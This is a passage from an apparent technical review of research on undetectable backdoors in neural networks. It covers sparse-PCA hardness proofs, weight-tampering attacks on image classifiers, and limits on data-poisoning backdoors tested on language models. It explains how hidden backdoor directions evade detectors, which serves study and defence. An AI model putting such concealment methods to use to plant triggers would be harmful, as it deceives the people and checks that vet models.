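A second result covers detectors that see the whole network and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the other assumes the same of certain problems involving hidden sparse structure. Goldwasser and colleagues do not expect data poisoning to achieve the same secrecy, because existing spectral methods can find its traces.

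Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second result to pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their proof relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Someone receives t random vectors in d dimensions and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

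N(0, I) or N(0, I + θ·vvᵀ)

In the first, the vectors vary equally in every direction. In the second, they vary slightly more along a hidden unit vector v with only k non-zero entries. The assumption is that when k is at most about √d, and θ is small compared with k·√(log d / t), no efficient algorithm beats guessing by a margin that stays above zero as d grows.

The theorem compares two versions of one pre-trained classifier. The reference version has random noise added to some of its weights, and the backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a component along a hidden direction. Subtracting the original weights and rescaling turns the altered columns of a weight matrix into samples from one of the two distributions above. A detector that could distinguish the two versions could therefore solve sparse PCA. The result holds for a fixed number of altered layers as their width grows,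 even if the detector knows the original weights.

The choice of reference limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary networks. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy reference as clean, because it makes almost the same predictions as the original. In their tests, the two networks' predictions matched on 97% to nearly 100% of images. But people do not normally release networks with this noise added, and the theorem does not rule out that a detector trained on ordinary networks could detect the noise itself.

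The theorem is also asymptotic, whereas the networks tested had layers 384 to 4,096 wide. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference kept the original accuracy of 86.8%, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell them apart with an ordinary test set. The vision transformer is a better example of a hidden backdoor, since its accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3% and the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

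Three existing detectors, all of which reconstruct triggers, had a mean advantage of 0.12 across three datasets, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Testing the linear classifier or the final-layer signature on the same networks would show whether weight-based methods do better at these sizes.

No similarly practical result exists for language models. Choudhary and colleagues note that Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to arbitrary networks, including language models, but their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

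### How orthogonal the hidden direction is

A separate theorem in the same paper shows that the backdoor works if the hidden direction is orthogonal to both the clean weight columns and the features of clean images. Choudhary and colleagues measured the cosines and compared them with √(k/d), their reference value for a random sparse direction. The ranges below cover CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB.

| Network | Layer width d | Reference √(k/d) | Cosine with weights | Cosine with features |
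|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 0.088 | 0.017–0.058 | 0.195–0.300 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.207 | 0.222–0.257 | 0.266–0.312 |
| Vision transformer | 384 | 0.222 | 0.070–0.127 | 0.112–0.178 |

In the vision transformer, both cosines are below the reference. In the other two networks, the feature cosines are 1.3 to 3.4 times the reference. The researchers explain that the direction in their experiments came partly from the network's own responses to images, so it was not a random sparse vector like the one in the theorem. The weight cosines for ResNet-18 are above the reference on all three datasets, although the researchers describe the weight cosines as at or below it everywhere.

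The reference value, √(k/d), is also high, because it is the largest cosine that a direction with k non-zero entries can have with a vector whose entries all have the same size. When the signs are mixed, a typical cosine is about 1/√d, or 0.044 for the ResNet-18. By that standard, the model's weights overlap with the hidden direction five or six times as much as chance would predict.

This does not affect the proof of undetectability, which doesn't assume orthogonality, but it may help explain the lost accuracy. If the features of clean images already have a component along the hidden direction, the backdoor's weights will also disturb predictions on those images. The ConvNet and ResNet-18 had the larger feature overlaps relative to the reference and lost about 6 to 9 points of clean accuracy, while the vision transformer lost less than 1.5.

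### Boundaries that exist but may be impossible to compute

The attacker in these theorems controls the random numbers or the weights. An attacker who can only poison data can hide less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for the rule that decides whether an input counts as triggered, assuming the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples installs the backdoor, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a network that recognises the trigger about as accurately. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

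Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, attack success and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule improved together. When the secret was designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar network does not have. The result also does not provide a test for whether a network has a backdoor.

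For a known trigger, the boundary between clean and backdoored weights is the surface where backdoor loss equals a chosen threshold, and it is easy to check which side a network is on by running it on triggered images. Detection is harder when the trigger is unknown, because a general detector has to cover every trigger an attacker might have chosen.

Common poisoning attacks leave statistical traces that make backdoored networks easier to detect, and a classifier can learn these traces from enough similar networks. The classifier can fail when the training recipe changes, because it learned to separate the products of particular recipes. If sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient rule can separate all backdoored networks from all networks that behave cleanly, even though the two sets differ. In a layer 512 wide, for example, the 22 non-zero entries of a direction hidden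 in the weights could occupy any of about 10^38 sets of positions. Checking every set is infeasible, and the assumption is that no efficient alternative exists as layers get wider.
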